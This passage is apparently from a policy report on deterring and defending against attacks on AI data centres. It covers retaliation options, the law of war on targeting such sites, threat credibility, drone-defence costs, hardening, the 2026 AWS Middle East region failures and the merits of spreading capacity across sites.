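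Proxies are different because a state may be paying or directing them, and a threat can reach that state. Investigators then have to establish who gave the order as well as who carried it out. Turkish police made 85 arrests after an arson attack on a Starlink satellite station in Poland on 23 September, according to DCD's *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last month's arson attack*. The arrests show that policing can work across borders, but they don't by themselves establish whether anyone ordered the attack, since suspects may not know who they were ultimately working for.

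A government can threaten criminals with prison. Prosecutors are usually willing to charge people whom the police have caught with good evidence, so the threat is weak mainly because criminals may not be caught. In September, Dutch police arrested a suspected member of the hacking group ShinyHunters, with the FBI's support. CBS News' *Dutch National Police arrest member of group* reports the FBI's allegation that he and his associates had breached more than 140 organisations, often through cloud platforms, and extorted at least $70 million. But a week after his arrest, the group claimed to have hacked the FBI's jobs website. The police also need the government where a suspect lives to cooperate, so they can arrest someone in Amsterdam but may be unable to arrest someone in Russia for as long as Moscow wants to protect him.

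Extremists who oppose AI or technology may care less about prison, and they are hard to spot in advance. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* describes people with no common ideology or organisation, whose grievances range from lost jobs to surveillance and water use. On 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Four days later a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Neither attack killed anyone. The man accused of the Altman attack has pleaded not guilty. Police had arrested nobody for the Indianapolis shooting by late October. Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) reports a CSIS study that found no link between the attacks and no coordinated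 campaign.

Police can prevent some attacks by looking for signs of preparation, such as someone scouting a site, rather than for hostile opinions. The Counter Extremism Project wants data centre operators, utilities and local police to share information, because each may have only some of the evidence and an attacker may prefer a poorly guarded substation to the data centre itself. Arrests after an attack can still end a series of them. ABC News' *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026) reports that German police caught a suspect in several attacks on the country's power distribution systems.

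Most opponents of data centres break no serious law. Morales (2026) writes in *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting* that most of those arrested had acted peacefully and broken "petty rules". Heavy policing of such people could undermine deterrence, because someone who expects the same treatment for carrying a placard as for throwing a petrol bomb has less reason to avoid violence. The Counter Extremism Project therefore recommends open planning decisions and a real chance to appeal against them, alongside policing.

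## Threats of retaliation: options, law and credibility

A government that knows who attacked its data centres still has to choose a response. In the attacker's rule, the deterrent effect of retaliation depends on the loss it would inflict (L) and the attacker's estimate of the chance that it will happen (r). A higher L tends to come with a lower r, because governments are most reluctant to carry out the responses that would hurt an attacker most.

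### The range of responses

| Response | Cost to the attacker | Cost to the country responding |
|---|---|---|
| Public blame | Embarrassment, less room for denial next time | Exposure of intelligence sources |
| Indictments | Risk of arrest for named officials who travel | Disclosure of evidence, charges against its own officials in return |
| Sanctions | Lost trade, finance and technology | Lost sales, trade retaliation |
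| Cyber operations | Disruption, often temporary | Loss of the secret access it used |
| Military force | Deaths, destroyed equipment, possible war | Casualties, objections from allies, possible war |

The milder responses have a mixed record. In 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking American companies, and none has stood trial. In September 2015, after American officials signalled that they were preparing sanctions, President Xi Jinping agreed with President Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye then reported far fewer Chinese intrusions, but the decline had begun in mid-2014. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The 2015 threat is probably the nearest precedent for threatening sanctions over stolen model weights. It suggests that such a threat can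 bring some temporary restraint, although China's reorganisation of its army at the time may explain part of the decline.

Sanctions are better suited to deterring theft than sabotage, because mild penalties can't deter an attack that is worth a great deal to the attacker. In the invented example from the start of the report, the attacker expects to gain 80 from sabotage worth 100. Even if it is certain that it will face sanctions if identified, and the sanctions would inflict a loss of 60, its expected loss is only 5 + (0.9 × 1 × 60) = 59, so they don't deter it. From a theft worth 40, it would expect to gain only 32. The same sanctions would deter the theft even if the attacker put the chance of facing them once identified at 0.6, because its expected loss would be 37.

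At the other end of the range, a few governments have responded to hacking by bombing those responsible. The Atlantic Council (2021) cites Israel, which in 2019 bombed a building in Gaza that Hamas was using for cyber operations, and the United States, which carried out air strikes on the Islamic State's hackers. Both countries were already fighting these groups, so the examples are weak evidence of whether a country at peace would bomb another state for sabotaging a data centre.

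### Answering in kind

Hitting an attacker's data centres in return for an attack on one's own is a penalty that is easy to describe in advance, looks fair, and suggests a limit to the exchange. But it will hurt only an attacker that depends on data centres.

Russia depends more on domestic data centres than Ukraine does, according to *Data centre warfare* (2026), an analysis by DIESL, a research group at Aalto University in Finland. Ukraine moved its core government systems to American cloud providers in the first months of the 2022 invasion, and its largest bank reportedly did the same. Russian law requires companies to keep Russians' personal data inside the country, and sanctions have made services hosted abroad hard to use. Yandex's cloud business serves more than 50,000 companies. Russia has 4.2 gigawatts of data centre capacity, but much of it is for mining cryptocurrency and can't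 run the systems of a bank or a ministry.

Retaliation in kind should therefore have been an unusually strong threat for Ukraine to make, yet Russia hit data centres first and struck another in December, after Ukraine had retaliated against Yandex. One possible reason is that the retaliation hurt people who didn't choose Russia's targets. Only about 5 per cent of the Russian public-sector websites and email domains in DIESL's sample seemed to depend directly on Yandex, though some dependence may be hidden. Taxi passengers and shopkeepers bore much of the loss, and a government that doesn't face competitive elections can tolerate a lot of that kind of harm.

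Taxi and food delivery apps also failed in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan. In Tajikistan, about 11 per cent of public-sector domains appear to use Yandex for email. A country that retaliates against a shared cloud provider may lose goodwill among states that had no part in the original attack.

The United States has the opposite problem from Ukraine. It has more AI infrastructure than any other country, so an exchange in which each side lost a data centre would suit North Korea or Iran very well. With r at 0.5 in the invented example, L has to be at least 167 to deter the attack. If the attacker values all its data centres at 50, then even if retaliation against them were certain, it would expect to lose only 50, less than the 80 it hopes to gain. Washington would have to threaten something the attacker values more, such as its oil exports or its ports. Threatening data centres is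 better suited to China, which has many large ones and would struggle to replace its best chips, but the United States could still lose more in an exchange of strikes.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

International law has separate rules for when a state may use force and for what it may attack once fighting has begun. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that the rules on targets bind the aggressor and the victim equally. Whether Iran's strikes on the Gulf sites broke those rules therefore does not depend on who was to blame for the war.

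The central rule is Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. An attacker may aim at an object only if it is a military objective, which means it must pass two tests. Its nature, location, purpose or use must "make an effective contribution to military action", and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either test is civilian (Schmitt, 2026, *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*). The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the treaty, but Just Security treats the definition as universally accepted.

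Whether a data centre is a lawful target depends mainly on what it does now and what its users plan to do with it. A site that processes military intelligence or runs AI for planning operations contributes to military action, unlike one that only holds personnel records for park rangers. Amazon's contracts with the American military don't make all of its buildings lawful targets, because a building can be one only if it serves the military itself.

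Just Security also treats a data centre as civilian if its only connection with the war is that it once trained a model the military now uses. A data centre that runs the model for an army in combat, or is training the next version for that army, probably qualifies as a target. An enemy would find it hard to tell from outside whether a data centre was doing either.

The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt about an object must presume it is civilian. Iranian state television said Iran struck the Amazon sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy, but an attacker has to establish that role before it attacks. An article in Lawfare gives a different Iranian justification, that the American military used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations. Just Security found no public evidence of military use and declined to give a definite verdict. Opinio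 Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the strikes likely war crimes. On the public evidence, this harsher view looks more convincing, because Iran's first explanation was close to an admission that it didn't know what the sites were used for.

Economic damage is not a military advantage on the usual reading of the rule. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* sets out Schmitt's position that neither financial or psychological gains nor a general aim of pressing the enemy to give up counts. It also stresses that an attacker has to judge each facility separately, so evidence about one Yandex site would not justify attacking another. Retaliating against Russia, or hurting its economy, would not have been a sufficient reason for any of Ukraine's October strikes.

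Ukraine also had military aims, which might make its strikes lawful if the sites supported Russian operations. Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of war quoted by UA.News, said that storing military intelligence or running military AI could make a data centre a lawful target, but that hosting propaganda accounts could not. Joseph Jarnacki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, thought the strikes probably broke the law. The United States takes a broader view than most countries and accepts attacks on "war-sustaining" objects, such as oil facilities that pay for an enemy's army. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin (2025), in *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War*, include this category among the parts of the law that need reform. The broader view is awkward for the United States because an enemy could use it to justify attacking American AI companies, which contribute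 so much to the country's economy.

### Shared buildings and the defender's duties

Many cloud data centres could serve soldiers and civilians from the same hall. Under the prevailing view, military use of part of a building makes the whole building a military objective. An attacker must still obey the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians and civilian property is excessive compared with the military advantage.

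Lawyers disagree about how to apply this inside a data centre. Suppose one has 10,000 servers and an army uses 500 of them. The United States and Israel hold that an attacker can ignore the loss of the other 9,500 because they are part of the same target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the attacker has to count them and consider less destructive methods, such as disabling the 500 through a cyber operation.

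In either view, harm outside the building can count, but inconvenience can't. Just Security gives the example of people in Dubai who couldn't reach their bank accounts, which would count only if it led to something like severe hunger. The loss of medical services would count if it damaged people's health. DIESL mentions that the Yandex outages affected glucose monitors, which could be such harm. However, an attacker has to consider only the harm it could foresee. Cloud companies rarely disclose whose services run in which building, which helps protect customers from hackers but may also reduce their legal protection from missile attacks, because the harm to them is harder to foresee.

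*Clouds of war*, published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), argues that lawyers should assess the military advantage of destroying a site regardless of any backups. Just Security agrees that a data centre can still be a target if its data is backed up, but says backups reduce what the attacker gains by destroying it. The proportionality rule then permits less civilian harm. A military that backs up its data therefore makes it harder for an enemy to justify bombing a building it shares with civilians.

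Under Article 58 of the Protocol, defenders also have a duty to reduce the danger to civilians, which McKenzie and Massingham apply to the design of digital infrastructure. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, emphasise that peacetime choices about where to put data centres and how to protect them may decide what risks civilians face in a war. A government can't easily separate its systems from a hospital's once attacks have begun.

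Just Security describes several ways to separate military from civilian computing. A state can keep military work in its own facilities, as South Korea does with sensitive defence documents, or in separate modules like those Amazon builds for the Pentagon. If it has to share buildings, it can at least avoid those that serve hospitals and banks. The duty to separate covers only what is feasible, and Israel argues that commercial clouds give its forces computing power they couldn't get from state-owned data centres alone. Even where separation is feasible, it has the drawback of making the military site an unmistakable target, but it also removes an attacker's best excuse for hitting other sites.

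SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, thinks data centres should never be lawful targets, but it also wants governments and companies to take precautions to keep them from becoming targets. Harding, writing for CSIS, doubts that the law will restrain Iran or Russia. She is probably right that the law won't do so on its own, but it influences whether other countries regard retaliation as legitimate and join in. American complaints about Iran's strikes are weaker because, as Lawfare notes, American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres on 5 March.

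### What the victim may do in return

A country at peace may use force in self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter only "if an armed attack occurs". In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice reserved that term for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. In 2003 the court added that mining a single warship might be enough. The United States sets a lower threshold and claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force.

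A missile that destroys a large data centre would probably count as an armed attack even if nobody dies, because it uses military force to do massive damage. Malicious software that makes the cooling fail and burns out thousands of chips might count too, since the physical effect is similar. Corrupting a model's training data is harder to classify because every machine keeps working. The Tallinn Manual, an unofficial guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts couldn't agree on whether severe harm without physical damage could be enough. Stealing weights almost certainly isn't an armed attack.

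Even after an armed attack, a forceful response has to be necessary and proportionate to the purpose of defence. A 1970 UN declaration says that states must refrain from armed reprisals, so bombing a country purely to punish it is unlawful, which is a problem for deterrence by punishment. Governments tend to describe such strikes as preventing the next attack. In June 1993 the United States fired 23 cruise missiles at Iraq's intelligence headquarters over a plot two months earlier to kill former President Bush, and told the Security Council that it was acting in self-defence.

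When a government's unlawful act falls short of an armed attack, the victim can take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as disabling that government's servers, but are permissible because it broke the law first. Under the rules that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, countermeasures must not involve force. They have to be proportionate, reversible as far as possible, and aimed at making the other state stop or repair the harm. The victim normally has to give a warning first. If it disables the wrong government's servers, it has itself broken the law.

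Expelling diplomats, refusing to sell chips and many other sanctions are unfriendly but lawful, so a government can use them without proving that anyone broke international law. That makes them the safest response to the theft of model weights, because states have never clearly agreed that spying is unlawful.

In wartime, a reprisal is an otherwise unlawful attack meant to force an enemy to obey the law again. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids reprisals against civilian objects, and both Russia and Ukraine have joined the treaty. Britain has also joined, but reserved a right to respond to serious violations. The law is less clear for countries outside the Protocol, such as the United States, which has long objected to the ban.

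Between Russia and Ukraine, the ban leaves little legal room for retaliating in kind. Ukraine could lawfully attack a Yandex site that was a military objective whatever Russia had done, but Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres didn't make a civilian site a lawful target. To threaten retaliation lawfully, a country bound by the ban needs lawful targets that it has so far chosen to spare. It can then promise to keep sparing them as long as the enemy shows similar restraint.

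### Making a threat believable

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for leaders to show that they are not bluffing. Leaders "tie hands" when they ensure that they will be worse off if they later back down, usually by making the threat in public. They "sink costs" when they spend money up front that they can't get back, for instance on mobilising troops.

In Fearon's mathematical model, leaders never bluff with either signal. A signal convinces a rival only if bluffers would be unwilling to send it. Otherwise they would send it too, and the rival would stop believing it. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, because tying their hands costs them nothing if the threat succeeds, while sunk costs are lost either way. But tying their hands also creates the commitment trap, which raises the risk of war. Real leaders do sometimes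 bluff, which Fearon recognised as a puzzle for his model.

A government could tie its hands over the theft of model weights by passing a law that requires sanctions on any organisation that steals them. Congress did something similar in 2017, when it required the president to punish significant dealings with Russia's defence industry. The commitment trap is less of a worry with sanctions than with force. Sinking costs is a harder way to make retaliation believable. Air-defence batteries around an AI campus would show that the government values the site, but little about its willingness to strike back.

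Cyber retaliation is especially hard to advertise. A state can test a missile in public without making it less effective, but according to an article in War on the Rocks, demonstrating a cyber weapon can lead the other side to fix the weakness it exploits. If a government says it can shut down a rival's data centres, the rival therefore has to take that largely on trust.

Scholars also dispute whether a country's past behaviour makes its threats more believable. Daryl Press argued in his 2005 book *Calculating Credibility* that leaders in a crisis judge a threat mainly by whether the other side has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. In the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961, one of his cases, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly let his own deadlines pass, yet Western officials kept taking his threats seriously because Soviet power was growing. If Press is right,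 a president could ignore repeated thefts of model weights without weakening the credibility of a threat to retaliate for a missile strike.

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo challenged this in a 2015 article. They found that countries that had backed down in earlier disputes were more likely to face new challenges. They also argued that studying crises misses much of the effect, because a reputation for firmness may stop a crisis from starting. This is a strong objection to Press's choice of cases. They found only a correlation, though, and countries that back down may have other weaknesses that invite challenges.

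Both sides could be partly right. Past behaviour should matter most when a rival can't easily tell how much a government cares about something. Rivals know how the United States regards an attack on its cities, but they haven't seen it respond in peacetime to the destruction of a private company's data centre. Its first few responses to such attacks may therefore shape expectations more than Press's cases suggest.

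### When an attack destroys only machines

A data centre contains billions of dollars' worth of equipment and very few people, so an attacker could do enormous damage without killing anyone. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory air strike, saying it might have killed 150 people and was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". American forces instead carried out a cyberattack on computer systems that Iran's Revolutionary Guards used to plan attacks on oil tankers. An attacker could infer that destroying expensive machines is unlikely to provoke a deadly response, though the drone was worth much less than a large AI data centre.

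Survey experiments published in 2019 offer some evidence of how the public would react. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider presented Americans with cyber, conventional and nuclear attacks that had similar effects. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after the other kinds, which suggests that they did not judge attacks only by their effects. Kreps and Schneider described this as a firebreak, a line between cyber operations and physical force that people are reluctant to cross.

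In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) also used a survey experiment on public support for retaliation, but they offer another explanation. They argue that how covert an attack is matters most, meaning how certain the victim is about who did it and how soon it finds out. The two explanations are hard to separate outside a survey, because cyberattacks are usually more covert than missile strikes. Both imply that a saboteur has less reason to fear retaliation than a state that sends drones.

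Another survey, by Leal and Musgrave, bears more directly on attacks that kill nobody. Inkstick, a foreign policy magazine, reports that respondents wanted harsher retaliation for cyberattacks that did more harm, and the most drastic retaliation for those that killed large numbers of people. But they thought billions of dollars of economic damage deserved the same retaliation as several deaths. The World (2022) quotes the researchers' conclusion that there is "no bright line" between severe and less severe attacks, and that the public prefers to answer cyberattacks with cyberattacks.

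An attack can produce a demand for retaliation without killing anyone. A drone strike that wrecked a $10 billion campus in Virginia would be open and physical, and a president who did nothing would probably face strong criticism. Software sabotage that ruined a $150 million training run would be covert, less costly and harder to explain to voters. Rivals should assign the two attacks different values of r, and a government that threatens the same response to both will be less believable when it threatens to retaliate for sabotage.

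This evidence has limits. People answering a questionnaire don't bear the consequences of a war. Leal and Musgrave asked about cyberattacks in general, not attacks on AI companies, and voters may feel less sympathy for a large technology firm than for a hospital. Presidents also have information and fears that respondents lack, as Trump's decision in 2019 suggests.

### Threats against a state already at war

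Deterrence by punishment is weaker in wartime. The Intercept (2026) describes Iran's strikes on the Amazon sites as retaliation for the American and Israeli bombing campaign. A threat to bomb Iran for hitting data centres would have done little to deter it, because its enemies were already bombing it.

The attacker's rule depends on the extra loss that an attack would bring. In the invented example, an r of 0.5 was enough to deter the attack when L was 200. Suppose that the attacker's enemy has already destroyed most of what it could threaten, and L falls to 60. The expected loss is then 5 + (0.9 × 0.5 × 60) = 32, far below the expected gain of 80, so the attack is worthwhile. Better attribution or firmer promises can't deter it, because the attacker would lose only 65 even if attribution and retaliation were both certain.

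A state may also come to lose more by holding back. If its drone launchers are being destroyed, it has reason to use them while it can. If it would lose 30 by waiting, L would have to be at least 233 to deter it, which is more than the threat was worth before the war.

Threats can still work in a war if each side has something left to lose. Germany and the Western Allies bombed each other's cities for years in the Second World War but never used poison gas against each other's armies or cities. Fear of retaliation was probably one reason, along with poor preparation and doubts about how useful gas would be. In the example, the threat would be strong enough again if the defender had spared targets whose loss would raise L back to 170.

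A country fighting for survival may lose more by sparing an enemy's valuable targets, such as refineries or data centres, than it gains from the restraint it hopes for in return. It also has to spare them consistently. If it destroys them for some unrelated reason, it has no threat left, and the enemy learns that restraint does not protect its sites.

### Escalation and the cost of never responding

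Retaliation can lead to counter-retaliation and a larger war, but scholars disagree about how likely this is after a cyberattack. Healey and Jervis (2020) set out both positions. Pessimists see states moving closer to causing deaths and major destruction outside wartime, and think one mistake could start a war. Optimists reply that no cyberattack has yet warranted an armed response. Israel's strike in Gaza is a possible counterexample, although it took place during an existing conflict.

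In *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, Jensen and Valeriano (2019) concluded from simulations and surveys that cyber operations tend to offer a way out of a crisis. The American response to Iran in 2019 fits this finding, since hacking a database let the president respond without killing anyone. But this evidence is about cyber responses, and it gives a government much less reason to expect that it could answer the bombing of its data centres by bombing another country's without escalating the crisis.

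Shared computer systems create a further danger between nuclear powers. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* warns that malicious software could spread by accident from ordinary military networks to nuclear ones, or that a state might mistake spying for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. An operation against a cloud provider could carry the same risk if the provider hosted military systems that the retaliating state didn't know about.

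*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested such fears in a wargame with 580 players. Players who worried that their nuclear systems could be hacked did not rush to use the weapons first. Players who were confident that they could hack the other side posed the greater danger, because they were more willing to attack its nuclear forces. A government choosing a cyber response should therefore worry about overestimating its own abilities as well as the other side's reaction.

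Never responding is also dangerous. An attacker that is sure it won't face retaliation has only its own costs to consider, which are 5 in the example. With a 0.8 chance of success, an attack would be worthwhile if the damage were worth more than about 6 to the attacker. A government with strong defences might accept this for small intrusions, but it would invite many of them.

As a rough illustration, suppose each attack costs the victim $3 billion and retaliating would prevent one further attack. If retaliation carries a 2 per cent chance of a wider war, it is worthwhile only if that war would cost less than $150 billion. A clash with a weak state might stay below that figure, but a war between the United States and China would cost many times more. Sanctions might carry only a 0.02 per cent chance of war, which would raise the break-even figure to $15 trillion. Although sanctions would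 prevent fewer attacks, a government facing a nuclear-armed rival has good reason to start with them and keep force for attacks that are much more destructive or that continue after the sanctions.

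## Defence and redundancy

A country that doubts it could identify or punish an attacker can still make an attack less worthwhile in four main ways. Active defence means shooting down or jamming incoming drones and missiles. Hardening means building a site to survive a hit, for instance by putting its data halls underground. Dispersal means spreading the same computing power over more places. The fourth way is to have spare capacity and fast repair, so that work can continue or resume after a loss.

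These measures affect different terms in the attacker's rule. Active defence lowers the chance of success (p) and forces the attacker to send more drones, which raises its costs (c). Hardening also lowers p, or limits the damage from a drone that gets through. Dispersal and spare capacity mostly reduce what the attacker gains from each hit (V).

In the base example, the attacker expects to gain 80 and lose 59, so it attacks. Air defence that cuts p from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces the expected gain to 50, and redundancy that halves V reduces it to 40, so either would deter the attack. But both results depend on the threat of retaliation, which accounts for 54 of the 59. If the attacker is sure that nobody will retaliate, it expects to lose only 5, and it still expects to gain 25 when both measures are in place, so denial has to be very thorough to work on its own. Denial can still make up for a weakened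 threat. In the wartime example, where the expected loss fell to 32, neither measure alone would deter the attack, but both together would.

### The price of shooting down drones

Iran's Shahed-136 drone costs roughly $20,000 to $50,000, according to OPB's *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare* (2026). CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* gives prices of about $4 million for a Patriot missile and $2,000 to $4,000 for the interceptor drones that Ukraine uses.

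An attack with 20 Shaheds at $35,000 each costs $700,000. Firing one Patriot at each costs the defender $80 million, about 114 times as much. Sending three $3,000 interceptor drones at each Shahed costs $180,000, less than the attack. Ukrainian officials claim that interceptors succeed more than 60 per cent of the time. At 60 per cent, all three would miss the same Shahed in about 6 per cent of cases (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), so on average 1.3 of the 20 Shaheds would get past them. Firing a Patriot at each of those adds about $5 million. This estimate is optimistic because it treats each miss as independent, when fog, jamming or a late warning could make all three interceptors miss.

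*Low cost, high stakes*, by the journalist Thomas Harding (2026), quotes the missile expert Jeremy Binnie as saying that defenders should weigh the cost of an interceptor against what they might lose without it. This is often a better comparison than the price of the drone. The first gigawatt of the Stargate campus in the UAE will cost $30 billion. If a hit destroyed even 1 per cent of that, the loss would be $300 million, so it would be worth spending $80 million on Patriots to prevent it.

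The exchange ratio matters more in a long campaign. CSIS counts 1,422 drones and 246 missiles detected over the UAE between 1 and 8 March. THAAD interceptors, which can stop ballistic missiles, cost $12 million to $15 million each, according to ORF Middle East's *Rewriting the missile math*. Firing one Patriot at every drone and one THAAD at every missile would have cost about $9 billion, or $1.1 billion a day. ORF Middle East cites a reported figure of about $1 billion a day, which looks plausible on this estimate, although defenders also use cheaper weapons and sometimes fire twice. Few countries could keep that up for months, and interceptors are slow to manufacture. An attacker can exhaust the defender's interceptors by firing at anything worth defending, then attack the data centres.

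An attacker can also restore its chance of success by launching more drones. Suppose the defences stop 84 per cent of drones, as they would with two interceptors per drone in the example above. If one hit is enough, an attacker has about a 50 per cent chance of success with four drones and nearly 80 per cent with nine. The five extra drones cost about $175,000. Air defence deters much better when an attacker needs more than one hit, which is a good reason to combine it with hardening.

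Active defences can hit the wrong aircraft. During the same week in March, Kuwait's air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake. An air-defence battery beside a data-centre campus in Virginia would operate near civilian aircraft every day, even though an attack might never happen.

### Hardening

According to Larry Hall, who owns a bunker company, building a data centre in an underground bunker in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice as much as building above ground (Jones, 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). He estimates that it takes more than three years, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. Because Hall sells bunkers, he has little reason to exaggerate their cost.

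The extra cost looks modest beside the price of the chips. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, was planned at about 4 million square feet for 1.2 gigawatts. At that density, a gigawatt needs about 3.3 million square feet, so an extra $1,000 per square foot would add $3.3 billion, or 11 per cent of a $30 billion project. Hall's prices come from much smaller buildings, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. The delay may hurt more than the extra cost, because a company that opens a year late loses a year of revenue and perhaps its place among the leading AI developers.

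A builder cannot put all of a data centre underground. Almost all the electricity it uses turns into heat, which has to escape through coolers exposed to the air, and the power usually arrives through a substation on the surface. A hit on the cooling plant may therefore shut down a data centre in a deep bunker even if its chips are intact. The bunker would still help, because replacing pumps is cheaper than replacing a hall full of processors.

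Some hardening is cheap. At one of the UAE sites struck in March, firefighters shut off both the mains power and the generators, and AWS then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on, according to Baxtel, a data centre directory. An operator can agree in advance with the fire service on which parts of a building to isolate. It can also divide the halls so that water used to fight a fire in one doesn't ruin the equipment in the next.

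The UAE is considering nearly all of these measures for its planned 5-gigawatt AI campus. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the authorities were revising the plan (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). The original design was a single ten-square-mile site. Most of the capacity will now probably go to a network of sites around the country, some of them underground, and the most sensitive data may go inside mountains. The UAE is also considering interceptors, jammers, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. The first gigawatt will probably stay where it is, with some protection added. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was going ahead as planned. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost.

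### How an entire cloud region failed

AWS divides its cloud into regions, including one in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Each of these two has three availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres with their own power and network connections. The zones are meant to back each other up. They have to be close together to copy data almost instantly, so AWS keeps the zones in a region within 100 kilometres of one another.

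A bank can run its payment system in two zones at once, so that if a fire closes one, the other takes over. Some services, including AWS's main storage service, automatically spread data over at least three zones. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that customers are responsible for copies outside the region.

In the UAE this arrangement worked at first. When one zone lost power on 1 March, AWS said the others were working normally. Then a second zone went down and the third developed problems. With two zones badly affected, many attempts to store or retrieve data failed. Customers who tried to leave found that some of AWS's backup and migration tools were impaired too, according to an AWS notice of 4 March copied in Securiti's *Major Service Disruption* (2026).

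The design protects customers well against accidents, because separate accidents rarely happen at the same time. Suppose each of three zones has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. At least two will fail in about 0.03 per cent of years. Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance of war, and that in a war each zone has an even chance of being hit. The chance of losing at least two zones to war is then 2.5 per cent, more than 80 times as high. A third zone 50 kilometres away does little to reduce this risk, because the same drones can reach it.

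AWS's Bahrain region failed more slowly. One zone went down in early March, and AWS told customers to restart their work in the unaffected zones or in another region. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) records that AWS also advised those who could to back up data outside the region. A second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline. Kong, a software company and one of the AWS customers affected, declared an "indefinite outage" of its Middle East service on 2 April and told its users to move to Europe, Australia, India or the United States, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026).

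On 15 September AWS gave up on restoring data held only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). It was still working on the other two UAE zones. AWS said that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

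Most customers in both countries had already resumed operations elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach. The case therefore supports redundancy between distant regions rather than neighbouring zones. The weeks between the two failures in Bahrain also helped a great deal, since most customers moved in that time. If both zones had failed on the same morning, many more customers might have lost their data. An attacker that mainly wants to destroy data therefore has reason to hit every zone at once.

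Repair took much longer than relocation. At the end of April, Amazon expected recovery in the UAE to take several months, and 37 services were still disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In September, Amazon was still promising an update "in the coming months".

### The same computing power at one site and at ten

Suppose a company needs 1 gigawatt of AI computing and can build it at one site or spread it across ten, at $30 billion per gigawatt either way. The nearest available figure for the cost of guarding a site is $20 million, the price of a counter-drone system. Its seller said in October that an American company had ordered the system for an oil and gas facility in the Middle East (Aviation Week's *U.S. Commercial Firm Orders Drones To Defend Overseas Infrastructure* (2026)).

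| | One site | Ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of each site | 1 gigawatt | 100 megawatts |
| Share lost if a strike destroys a site | 100% | 10% |
| Spare capacity needed to replace that loss | 1 gigawatt ($30 billion) | 100 megawatts ($3 billion) |
| Sites to guard, including the spare | 2 | 11 |
| Counter-drone systems at $20 million each | $40 million | $220 million |

Dispersal saves $27 billion on spare capacity and adds only $180 million to the cost of guarding the sites. Even if ten small sites cost 20 per cent more to build than one large one, because each needs its own substation, cooling plant and staff, the company would still save a lot of money, but only if it would otherwise have bought full backup. To a company that plans to buy no backup, ten sites are just an extra expense, and most companies probably see them that way.

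Dispersal also makes a large attack more expensive. If damage worth 100 to the attacker is spread evenly across ten sites, destroying one is worth 10, and with p at 0.8 the expected gain is 8. Attacking all ten still brings an expected gain of 80, but if each attack costs 5, the attacker now spends 50 on drones and crews. It also expects to lose 54 from retaliation. The total of 104 exceeds the expected gain, so the attacker would be deterred without any change in the threat.

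Spreading capacity across ten sites helps less if one operation can hit several of them. Ukraine struck three Yandex sites in four days in October, and surviving three losses would take 30 per cent spare capacity, rather than the 10 per cent needed to survive one. A shared weakness, such as a common software control system or a single fibre route, could disable all ten sites together. Defences are also harder to concentrate across ten sites. A government with 100 interceptors can put them all at one campus or ten at each site, but if it splits them, the attacker can choose a site where its drones would outnumber the interceptors.

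### What can be copied and what can't

Model weights are the easiest part of an AI company's operations to duplicate. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 4 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary drives and can be copied over a 10-gigabit connection in under an hour. Companies should therefore keep copies at more than one site, so that a fire in one building cannot destroy the only copy.

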